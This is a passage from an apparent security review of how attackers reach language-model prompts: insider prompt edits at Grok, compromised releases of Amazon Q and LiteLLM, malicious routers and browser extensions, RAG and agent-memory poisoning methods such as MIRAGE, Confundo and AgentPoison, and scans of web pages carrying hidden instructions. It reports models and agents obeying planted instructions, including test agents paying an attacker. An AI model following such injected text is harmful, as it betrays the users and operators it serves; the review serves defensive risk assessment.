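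A thief who has only a hospital's key for a model provider can send new prompts at the hospital's expense, but can't alter a prompt that a doctor sends. Risk assessments sometimes treat all positions in the delivery chain as equivalent despite such differences. For example, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, lists device compromise, leaked access keys and man-in-the-middle attacks as alternative ways to compromise the "prompt channel".

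### An unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

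The known harm was unwanted political content in Grok's public replies. One came after a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The behaviour stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of the replies, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports, but xAI took more than a day to explain it.

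xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised new checks on employees' ability to modify them, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. This suggests that an employee was responsible, although someone using an employee's stolen account would have had the same access. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The company's admission that its prompt changed is credible because it was embarrassing. Its claim that nobody in charge approved the change is harder to check.

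The Grok incident is a rare documented case in which an attacker used write access to a live product's prompt to change its behavior. But the edit was an instruction, and xAI's account mentions no demonstrations. It was also a poor way to influence people secretly, because it affected even conversations about baseball. An edit that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

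An insider's other options depend on their account's permissions. An engineer who can release code could also read conversations, copy keys or alter the replies. But a company might let support staff edit prompts through a web page without giving them access to the code. The prompt may then be the only part of the system that those employees, or someone who steals one of their passwords, can access.

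### A hostile prompt in an Amazon Q release

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the project's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0.

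The bulletin doesn't quote the code or date the commit. *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (tagletech, 2025), a repost of a news story, says the commit was made on 13 July and included a prompt to delete system and cloud resources. Amazon released the commit on 17 July in an extension with nearly a million installs. A fixed version was out by 23 July, so the malicious version was the current release for about six days at most.

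AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's environment had changed. The first version of its bulletin, published on 23 July, credited security researchers with reporting the problem. BeyondMachines adds that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what the attacker called Amazon's "AI security theater". The first version also described the modification only as "attempted". The 25 July revision is the better one to cite because it confirmed that the code had reached users.

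The Amazon Q incident is good evidence that an outsider can get a prompt into a trusted product. It provides no evidence about the prompt's effect, because the planted text apparently never reached a model. The attacker also didn't need a prompt to delete files, since working code on a developer's computer could have deleted them directly. The attacker may have chosen a prompt as part of the demonstration.

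A compromised library would give an attacker similar power over the refund system. It could replace the eight demonstrations in memory while the application runs, leaving the original examples in the retailer's files, so reviewing and pinning the template wouldn't expose the change. The library could also copy customers' data or change the model's answer from "refuse" to "approve".

### Breached gateways: LiteLLM in March and October 2026

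LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that companies often run themselves. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026. On 24 March, they uploaded two to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both had malware in the file that runs the gateway, which searched for passwords and access keys. LiteLLM believed that the attack began with a compromised security scanner in its build process.

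FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company first reported the problem to PyPI. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital records almost three hours between upload and quarantine. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway) were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies.

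The October attack traces back to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but didn't revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, redirected the release process to a malicious repository, and used one stolen identity to trigger the release and another to approve it.

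The tampered LiteLLM release appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing the release at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20. LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the release, so a valid signature gave users no protection.

Cornelißen (2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*) reports that the malware took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database and installed a backdoor. Martin (2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could access. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

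The published accounts of both attacks describe stolen credentials and mention no altered prompts. Jensen and Wang say that inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to model providers. Someone with a backdoor on a company's gateway could have rewritten every prompt passing through it, but keys are easier to sell or use.

An accidental fault in July showed that a gateway can rearrange its customers' prompts for days without causing an error. Two LiteLLM versions moved system messages out of the conversation and into a separate field at the top of the request when the coding agent Claude Code used models through Amazon Bedrock. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the fault lasted from 4 to 10 July. The answers remained correct, and customers noticed only because stored prompts stopped matching and daily spending doubled or tripled. The fault did not change the prompts' wording,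 so it offers little evidence about whether altered demonstrations would go unnoticed.

### Routers that attack their own customers

Some companies and individuals sell or give away access to models through their own routers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code, about 2% of the total. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, 17 touched Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted, and one used a planted key to steal cryptocurrency.

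This is the best evidence that malicious intermediaries exist, but the sample leaned heavily towards free and informal services. The 2% figure therefore doesn't apply to gateways that companies run themselves or buy from established suppliers. The injecting routers altered the model's output by rewriting tool calls, the structured requests for an agent to run a command. There is no record of them poisoning demonstrations.

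An honest router can expose its customers too. The researchers set up weakly protected decoys, and other people's traffic through them revealed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that a customer chooses only the first router in a chain. That router may pass the request to another that the customer knows nothing about.

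Fu and colleagues measured what happens when a router changes the model's response. They split a response r into the explanation that a developer reads and the actions that the agent carries out:

r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩

The simplest attack replaces the response with a malicious action. Another leaves the response's text and action intact and appends an action a⁺, giving ⟨r_txt, r_act ‖ a⁺⟩, where ‖ means "followed by". Subtler versions rewrite the explanation to match the malicious action, or generate a new response that blends the genuine answer with the attacker's.

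In a test with 400 malicious samples, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode all failed to stop the attacks at any level of subtlety when they had no extra protection. This is not very surprising, because an agent that approves its own actions will normally carry out any valid command it receives. Lists of permitted commands and a second model's review helped, but neither fully solved the problem.

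As with BadChain, poisoning demonstrations is an indirect method for a gateway attacker, who could get a refund approved by changing one word of the model's answer.

### Browser extensions and the chat box

A browser extension can access the user's message before TLS encrypts it. LayerX, which sells browser security, publicized this in 2025 as "Man-in-the-Prompt". Its *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that the chat box is usually part of the web page's document, so an extension whose scripts run on that page can read or rewrite the text in the box.

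LayerX built an extension that opened ChatGPT in a background tab, submitted a query, sent the answer to an outside server and deleted the conversation. A second test used Google's Gemini assistant to retrieve private files from a user's account. LayerX says the extension needed no special permissions. Its script still had to run on the right page, and *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that an extension's manifest lists the pages where its scripts run.

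LayerX demonstrated that extensions can alter prompts but didn't report criminals doing so. It also named several legitimate prompt-management extensions that write to chat boxes, which shows that this access is ordinary but not that anyone has abused it.

The documented attacks mostly involve theft. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes extensions that copied users' prompts and the answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek and sent them to the attacker every 30 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) identifies two extensions with about 600,000 and 300,000 users. Another 16 extensions stole the tokens that keep users logged in to ChatGPT, according to Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). Those tokens gave the attacker the same access to an account as its owner had.

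Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions and found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported. Some hijacked queries by redirecting searches to the attacker's site. This is the closest observed behaviour to prompt tampering, but it doesn't edit a prompt on its way to a model. Unit 42 found extensions that could replace the browser's own functions for sending data, route traffic through an outside server, or run an attacker's code in pages where the victim was logged in. Any of these capabilities might support prompt tampering, but the observed uses were mainly surveillance, theft and redirection.

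In the refund system, the eight examples are on the retailer's server, where an extension in a customer's browser cannot reach them. A hostile extension in an employee's browser is more dangerous if the employee edits prompts through a web page, because it could change the examples, and the retailer's records would attribute the change to the employee, an insider.

A browser extension has more influence over examples in a consumer chatbot when users type their own. It could change both the examples and the question, which is the access BadChain needs. It could also rewrite the answer on the page, so the objection that prompt access makes the attack unnecessary still applies. Editing the prompt has a clear advantage when the attacker wants the chatbot to do something that a changed web page can't, such as searching the user's email, though a plain instruction would be enough for that, without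 altered examples.

### When demonstrations are worth changing

The most plausible attacker can edit the prompt but can't change the code or the model's answers. Suppose a support employee at the retailer wants certain late claims approved for a friend. An instruction to approve them would look suspicious to a colleague reviewing the prompt, so the employee instead changes two of the eight examples to show similar claims being approved. That change could pass as a generous reading of the policy, and the employee can call it a mistake if anyone objects.

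The plan still depends on the model following the examples, and a clear written policy elsewhere in the prompt might outweigh them. It also works best when nobody compares refund decisions with the policy afterwards. An employee who can approve refunds directly has a simpler way to help the friend.

If model providers signed their responses, the retailer could confirm that an answer came from the model unchanged. Crosley reports that the router study recommends this and found no major provider doing it. But if the signature covered only the answer, a malicious gateway could still alter the demonstrations, obtain the wrong decision from the genuine model, and pass it back with a valid signature. Poisoning the prompt would then be one of the few attacks left to the gateway, although a hidden instruction would usually be simpler than false examples. For the retailer to detect an altered prompt,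 the provider would also have to sign a fingerprint of the prompt it received, which the retailer could compare with what it sent.

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that covers both directions without the provider's help. Their system, AEGIS, handles the text inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The customer's software checks which program the enclave is running before sending anything. If b is the request the customer sends and b′ the one the provider receives, and r is the provider's response and r′ the one the customer accepts, the design aims for

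P(b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r) ≈ 0

In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack that *Your Agent Is Mine* defined, and added about six milliseconds to each request. This protection depends on secure hardware and starts only when the text leaves the customer's software. If an employee, a library or a browser extension has already changed the demonstrations, the enclave will still deliver the corrupted prompt.

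## Retrieved documents and web pages

Even if the retailer secured its eight demonstrations and every machine that handles them, an attacker might still reach the prompt through the policy pages. A search step chooses those pages for each request, so no developer reviews the prompt before it goes to the model. Businesses like RAG because they can correct the system by editing a document instead of retraining a model, but anyone else who can edit the document can change the system's behavior in the same way.

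### From document to prompt

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe the process formally. A collection D holds n documents, d₁ to dₙ. For a question q, a retriever returns the k most relevant ones, and the model answers using both:

D_q = Retrieve(q, D)

y = Model(q, D_q)

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into short passages called chunks. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually choose the chunk size by testing, and that 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) worked well in the paper's own system. A long returns policy could become twenty chunks, and the software may later retrieve one without the others.

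Next, the software builds an index of the chunks. Older indexes record how often each word occurs. Newer ones use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some systems use both.

When a customer writes in, the retriever compares the message with every chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

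where E(q) and E(d) are the lists of numbers for the question and the chunk. Suppose the system keeps the top three chunks, and the best honest ones score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74. An attacker's chunk that scores 0.75 gets in and pushes out the third. It doesn't have to be the best match in the collection.

Finally, the software inserts the selected chunks into the prompt. Hu and colleagues' template lists them under the heading "Context", without labeling them by author, and puts the question after them.

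### Demonstrations, false facts and hidden instructions

An attacker who edits a returns page could mislead the refund system in several ways:

- A poisoned demonstration describes an invented case and its outcome, such as a customer who returned worn boots after 70 days and got a refund.
- A false fact misstates the policy, for instance by giving the return period as 90 days instead of 30.
- A hidden instruction tells the model to approve the request, perhaps in white text on a white background.

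Researchers need separate evidence that a model resists commands in retrieved text and that it resists false facts there. A model trained to ignore the commands may still accept a false return period from a document, because retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to give the model facts from documents.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, tested planted instructions and false facts on the same questions, with and without a defence that paraphrases the retrieved text. On MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, paraphrasing cut the success rate of instructions from 48% to 15%, but that of the paper's own false-fact attack only from 40% to 39%. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, paraphrasing had more effect on false facts, which fell from 82% to 63%, than on instructions, which fell from 49% to 45%. A result for one kind of planted text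 is therefore a poor guide to the other.

In most recent research on poisoned documents, the attacker plants false claims. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the documents in *ToxicRAG* as declarative misinformation, distinct from prompt injection. Retrieval can also supply labelled examples, the setting ICLPoison assumes, but a system that fetches policy pages will retrieve such examples only if the pages contain them.

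Retrieval could help or hinder a poisoned demonstration. An invented customer's complaint resembles a real one, which should raise its similarity score. But splitting the document may put the complaint in one chunk and the decision in the next, leaving the model with half an example. We can't tell from the published success rates for false facts which effect would be stronger.

### Retrieval and influence

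A poisoned document has to meet two conditions, which Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, state formally. Let D′ be the collection after the attacker has added a document d*. For a question q, let A(q) equal 1 if the retriever returns d* among its top k results, and 0 otherwise. Let B(q) equal 1 if the model's answer supports the attacker's false claim, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the document that maximises the average of

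A(q) × B(q)

over the questions that users are likely to ask. These are the selection and effect factors from the earlier formula for an attack's success. Write access has dropped out, because D′ already contains the attacker's document.

The two conditions can conflict, since text that matches many questions may not persuade the model. In one of MIRAGE's tests on biomedical questions, an older attack called CorpusPoisoning got its document retrieved 48.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for MIRAGE. But once retrieved, the document misled the model in only 14.9% of cases, compared with 46.8% for MIRAGE.

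MIRAGE's headline success rates cover only cases where the retriever returned the poisoned document. The paper leaves the rate undefined where retrieval always failed, and its percentages are exactly consistent with this interpretation. The last column of this table multiplies the published retrieval and success rates to give the share of all questions on which the attack worked.

| Dataset | What the attacker falsifies | Document retrieved | Model misled, if retrieved | Both |
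|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe (recent events) | One fact | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| BioASQ | Facts throughout a document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| FinQA | Facts throughout a document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| TiEBe | Facts throughout a document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

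An attacker who targets one fact is far more likely to succeed than one who tries to corrupt everything a document covers. In the refund system, an attacker with a single page is more likely to change the return period than to rewrite the whole policy.

Retrieving more documents to dilute a poisoned one barely changed the attack's overall success rate when Chen and colleagues tested it on BioASQ with one target fact. The rate was 59.3% with five retrieved documents and 59.7% with twenty. With twenty, the system retrieved the poisoned document more often (95.1% of the time instead of 75.7%), but the model followed the false claim less often when that document was retrieved (62.8% instead of 78.3%).

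### What recent attacks assume

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, made poisoned document collections a standard research topic. The attacker usually has to add several passages for each target question. In the version that needs no access to the system's internals, the attacker starts each passage with the exact question, so that the retriever ranks it highly, and follows it with a false claim. The attacker therefore has to predict the user's wording.

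PoisonedRAG succeeds less often when it can insert only one passage per question or when the questions are rephrased. With one passage, Zhao and colleagues found that it succeeded on 34% of Natural Questions, 33% of questions from HotpotQA (which combine facts from several articles) and 14% of MS MARCO. Hu and colleagues found that rephrasing the questions lowered the success rates of earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, by a further 40–50%.

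Later papers have tried to remove such requirements. Chen and colleagues compared the assumptions behind 12 earlier attacks, counting variants separately. Seven needed the retriever's gradients, which an outsider rarely has, and six needed the exact question. Three needed a trigger in the user's question, as BadChain does.

In MIRAGE, the attacker adds one document without knowing the retriever, the model, the system's instructions, the rest of the collection or the users' questions, but does need a genuine document on the subject to start from. A language model extracts the facts from that document and invents questions about them in the style of six kinds of user, from novice to expert. The method works some of these questions into a falsified version of the document, then revises the draft repeatedly using a substitute retriever and model. Chen and colleagues tested the result on the datasets'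 real questions, which the attack had not used.

*Confundo* addresses a different weakness: many earlier tests used documents too short to split. In a practical system, a chunk boundary can cut a poisoned passage in two, and longer passages are more likely to be cut. If a 40-token passage is placed at random in a document with 128-token chunks and no overlap, a boundary falls inside it with probability 39/128, or about 30%. Texts from AuthChain, an earlier attack that cites invented authorities, averaged 115 words, or about 150 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. A text of that length is longer than a whole chunk, so the system will always split it.

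Hu and colleagues trained a small language model, Confundo, to write passages that still work after this preprocessing. During training, they cut each passage at a random point and rewarded the model according to whichever half worked better. They also rewarded passages that still worked when the question was rephrased. On questions about Harry Potter, with Llama3-8b writing the answers, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time and AuthChain 54%. Rephrasing the questions reduced Confundo's success by only 7%. Ordinary preprocessing therefore defeats many earlier attacks but not those designed to withstand it. A retailer that tests its system with an old attack could easily overestimate the system's safety.

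MONOLOGUE, an attack by Zhao and colleagues from October 2026, allows the attacker to ask seven questions and add one document. The attacker first asks the target question, then asks five follow-ups to find out which sources the system relies on and where its evidence is thin. The attacker's own models use the replies to write a document that presents the correct answer as the historical record, then reports an invented correction. After adding the document, the attacker asks the target question again to see whether the attack worked.

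With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of Natural Questions, 82% of HotpotQA and 40% of MS MARCO, where an older single-document attack reached 60%. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text was retrieved from a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages and then influenced the model's output. This is a stricter test than the one behind MIRAGE's headline figures.

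An attacker can easily ask a public chatbot seven questions, but this is harder if only employees can use the system, as with many internal assistants. An outsider attacking one of those would need access both to ask questions and to add the document.

ToxicRAG uses a similar story about updated knowledge but does not query the target in advance. It succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. However, the main tests used small collections. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. For MS MARCO, where the success rate was lowest, they indexed 9,139 genuine passages. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the Natural Questions result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a large archive.

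| Attack | What the attacker adds | What the attacker must know | Questions put to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, usual form | Several passages per question | The exact question | None in the black-box version |
| MIRAGE | One document | A genuine document on the subject | None |
| Confundo | One short passage per question, inside an innocent-looking document | The question, but not its exact wording | None |
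| MONOLOGUE | One document per question | The exact question | Seven |
| ToxicRAG | One document per question | The question | None |

The results in every row are for an attacker who can add text to the collection. Lu and colleagues state this assumption and leave whether any particular deployment grants that access outside the scope of their evaluation. That is sensible for an experiment, but anyone who uses the 91% figure in a risk assessment also needs to estimate the probability that an attacker has this access. The tests also used small or older models, so the rates may differ on the leading models of late 2026.

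### Who can write to each kind of collection

How hard it is for an attacker to add a document depends on the collection. Chen and colleagues justify assuming that attackers can do this by saying that RAG systems automatically collect text from forums, code repositories and social media. Some systems do, but a refund system that searches only the retailer's own policy pages doesn't.

| Collection | Who can add text | What an outsider still has to overcome |
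|---|---|---|
| Open web search | Anyone with a website | Competition from every other page on the subject |
| Public wiki | Almost anyone | Editors who may remove the text before the system copies it |
| Customer-ticket archive | Every customer, in their own tickets | Limits on which tickets the system retrieves for other people |
| Curated internal collection | Approved staff | Logins and review |

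The evidence of write access is strong for open web search. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found thousands of live pages with instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

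These proportions support a threat model in which the attacker publishes a page and waits for a system to retrieve it. They give less support to one in which the attacker plants text on a site the victim already trusts, although attackers did this in the remaining fifth of cases. If the retailer's search index included customer reviews alongside its policy pages, a customer could plant text in a review to attack the refund system.

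An attacker targeting web search can easily publish a new website, so the main difficulty is getting the search system to select it. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the attackers behind two campaigns manipulated search rankings to push their pages up the results.

The evidence on attacks through public wikis is mostly indirect. Arzanipour and colleagues list Wikipedia and Reddit as possible sources for a RAG collection, which explains why an attacker would be interested in them but not how often an attack would work. If a system copies a wiki once a week and editors remove a false statement after six hours, an edit made at a random time has a 6/168 chance, or about 3.6%, of getting into the copy. An attacker who knows the schedule could do much better. A paper that assumes a poisoned wiki should therefore report how often the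 system copies pages and how quickly editors correct them.

A test at the Dutch bank Bunq provides the closest evidence for customer-ticket archives. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a tester sent a customer €0.02 with instructions for the AI assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. The tester needed no access to the customer's device or account.

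The bank's records were well protected against intruders, but they were designed to accept text from anyone who could send a payment. Support tickets are open to outsiders in the same way. Getting hostile text selected was easier at Bunq than it would be in the refund system, because the payment went straight into the victim's own records. A hostile ticket would have to resemble a later customer's problem, and the retailer would have to let the system use one customer's ticket to answer another customer.

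Outsiders can put text in an email inbox, just as they can in a payment description. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере*, reports a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which the victim asks an AI assistant to sort the mail. Hidden instructions in one message, even if the victim never opened it, could then make the assistant read files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts.

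A curated internal collection, such as the retailer's policy pages, is hardest for an outsider to change. The attacker would have to be an employee, steal an employee's login, or get hostile text into something an employee adds to the collection, such as a supplier's manual. None of the four recent attack papers measures how often this happens. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt shows that someone may misuse internal access, but that edit changed a prompt, not a document.

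The word "insider" can obscure whether an attacker can edit documents or only read them. Arzanipour and colleagues divide attackers into four types by whether they can inspect the model's internals and whether they know the training data or the documents. Their strongest type, the "aware insider", meets both criteria, but neither criterion covers whether the attacker can change a document. A support agent who can edit the returns page but has never seen the model's weights is more dangerous to the retailer than an engineer with read-only access to everything.

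### How common injections are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count so far of prompt-injection phrases on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.

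Many matches were false positives, because articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped and checked the candidates and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages and eleven hosts per million. Two other search services, Censys and Shodan, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, but the researchers had used those services to look for injections, so the larger figures don't give a rate.

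A few people or tools produced most of the text. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Many injections also lasted, since 65.8% of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year before the snapshot already contained one.

The researchers sorted the full set by purpose, and an injection could have more than one.

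| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, person or website | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Many of these authors were defending their own sites against AI companies' crawlers, and few seem to have been trying to steal money or data. But 157 of the disruptive injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Such a command could do serious damage if an agent with the right permissions executed it.

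About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in the Common Crawl sample were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A RAG system that keeps only a page's text would discard the headers, so the total overstates how many injections would reach its prompt.

To test whether the injections work, the researchers drew 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

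Models obeyed hidden instructions more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of the time) than as HTML code or a structured snapshot (1.1%) or as the server's full response (0.2%). Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. The smallest models obeyed most often, at 8% on plain text. But the low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because those inputs were often too long for the models, which failed in 20.3% of HTML trials and 25.8% of full-response trials.

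Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. In six trials, a model warned about the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

These trials measure only the effect of an injection once a model reads it, because the researchers gave every model a page containing one. They also tested only one task, which was harmless. An agent that can spend money or run commands might be more or less likely to follow an injected instruction, and the consequences of following it would be worse.

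In April 2026, Google published a separate scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, efforts to keep AI agents away, and some guidance meant to help readers. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks and used none of the advanced methods in published research.

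Google also compared snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't say whether the snapshots were the same size, and it gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure suggests growing interest but can't show how large the threat is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as gradually filling with traps for AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with eight pages in a million.

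Both scans would miss many injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including the inboxes, payment records and tickets discussed above. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues add that their phrase list could miss disguised wording and languages other than English, and that they didn't examine images, so they present their count as a lower limit. Google's method also depends on known phrases, and Gemini could have dismissed a well-disguised injection as part of the page.

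Most importantly, both scans miss text that contains no instruction. A page that gives the wrong return period, or describes a refund that never happened, would match none of the phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they confirmed tried to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases of that kind. Neither scan shows how common false facts or poisoned demonstrations are.

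### Attacks reported in 2026

Security companies found more determined attackers by watching live traffic. In March 2026, Unit 42 described a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, so the page is good evidence only of a criminal's intention.

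Mascellino describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July. One used a page that imitated the documentation for a Python library, with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent to the page with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and instructed agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly classified it as legitimate, but no model made that mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

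The four payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and the report names no victim. The sites were real, though, and already ranked high in search results. An attacker who asks for $3 may also escape notice, because few people would investigate such a small charge from a coding agent.

Forcepoint, another security company, found ten live injections in April, with aims that included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Its researcher Mayur Sewani, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, pointed out that the harm depends on the agent's privileges, so a browser assistant that can only summarise is low risk. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

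None of these reports confirms a loss to a real user, but losses may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Victims may not know why an agent made a payment, companies have reasons to keep quiet, and a firm that detects hostile pages usually can't see what happened to the people whose agents visited them. The reports prove that attackers are trying, but a risk assessment needs other evidence to estimate how many succeed.

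The attackers in these cases relied on instructions and false claims, and the reports contain no poisoned demonstrations. Instructions suit the open web better than demonstrations, which are useful only when the model's task resembles the example. Someone who plants text on a public page rarely knows what task an agent will be doing when it reads the page.

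## Agent memory as a source of examples

An attacker who poisons an agent's memory can predict its future tasks better than one who plants text on a public web page, because the memory holds records of the agent's own work. Many agents save each query together with the reasoning that followed. When a new query q arrives, the agent finds the k most similar old queries and puts their records in the prompt as examples. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe a prompt of this form:

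p = [(q₁, R₁); … ; (qₖ, Rₖ); q]

where Rᵢ is the stored reasoning for query qᵢ.

The records in an agent's memory are the closest modern counterpart to the demonstrations in the attack papers, and the refund system's past cases work the same way. EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about patients by writing database code, starts with four such records and adds more as people use it.

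### AgentPoison: direct access to the memory

BadChain's poisoned demonstrations are always in the prompt, but an agent that retrieves its examples from memory may never select the poisoned ones. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a trigger that influences both retrieval and the answer. The attacker adds a few records to the agent's memory, in which an ordinary query containing the trigger is followed by a harmful action. When a later query contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve those records and copy the action.

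The agent's search compares embeddings, as newer document indexes do. The attack looks for a trigger t that minimises

−U(t) + λV(t)

where U(t) is the average distance between triggered queries and the clusters that ordinary queries form, V(t) is the average distance between triggered queries and their own mean, and λ sets the balance between the two. Triggered queries then form a tight group far from everything else. The poisoned records contain the same trigger, so they belong to that group and the search finds them first. Further constraints keep the trigger readable and make the model more likely to take the harmful action.

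Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's memory of about 23,000 experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 to EHRAgent's memory. Almost every attack on EHRAgent succeeded when its memory held only its four original records, so they added 700 unpoisoned records before the test. On average, 81.2% of queries containing the trigger retrieved only poisoned records, and the attack had its intended final effect 62.6% of the time.

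The 62.6% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one test of the question-answering agent, BadChain scored 45.1% on the same measure, even though only 1.2% of queries retrieved nothing but poisoned records and none of those led to the target action. That agent got about half its questions wrong without any attack.

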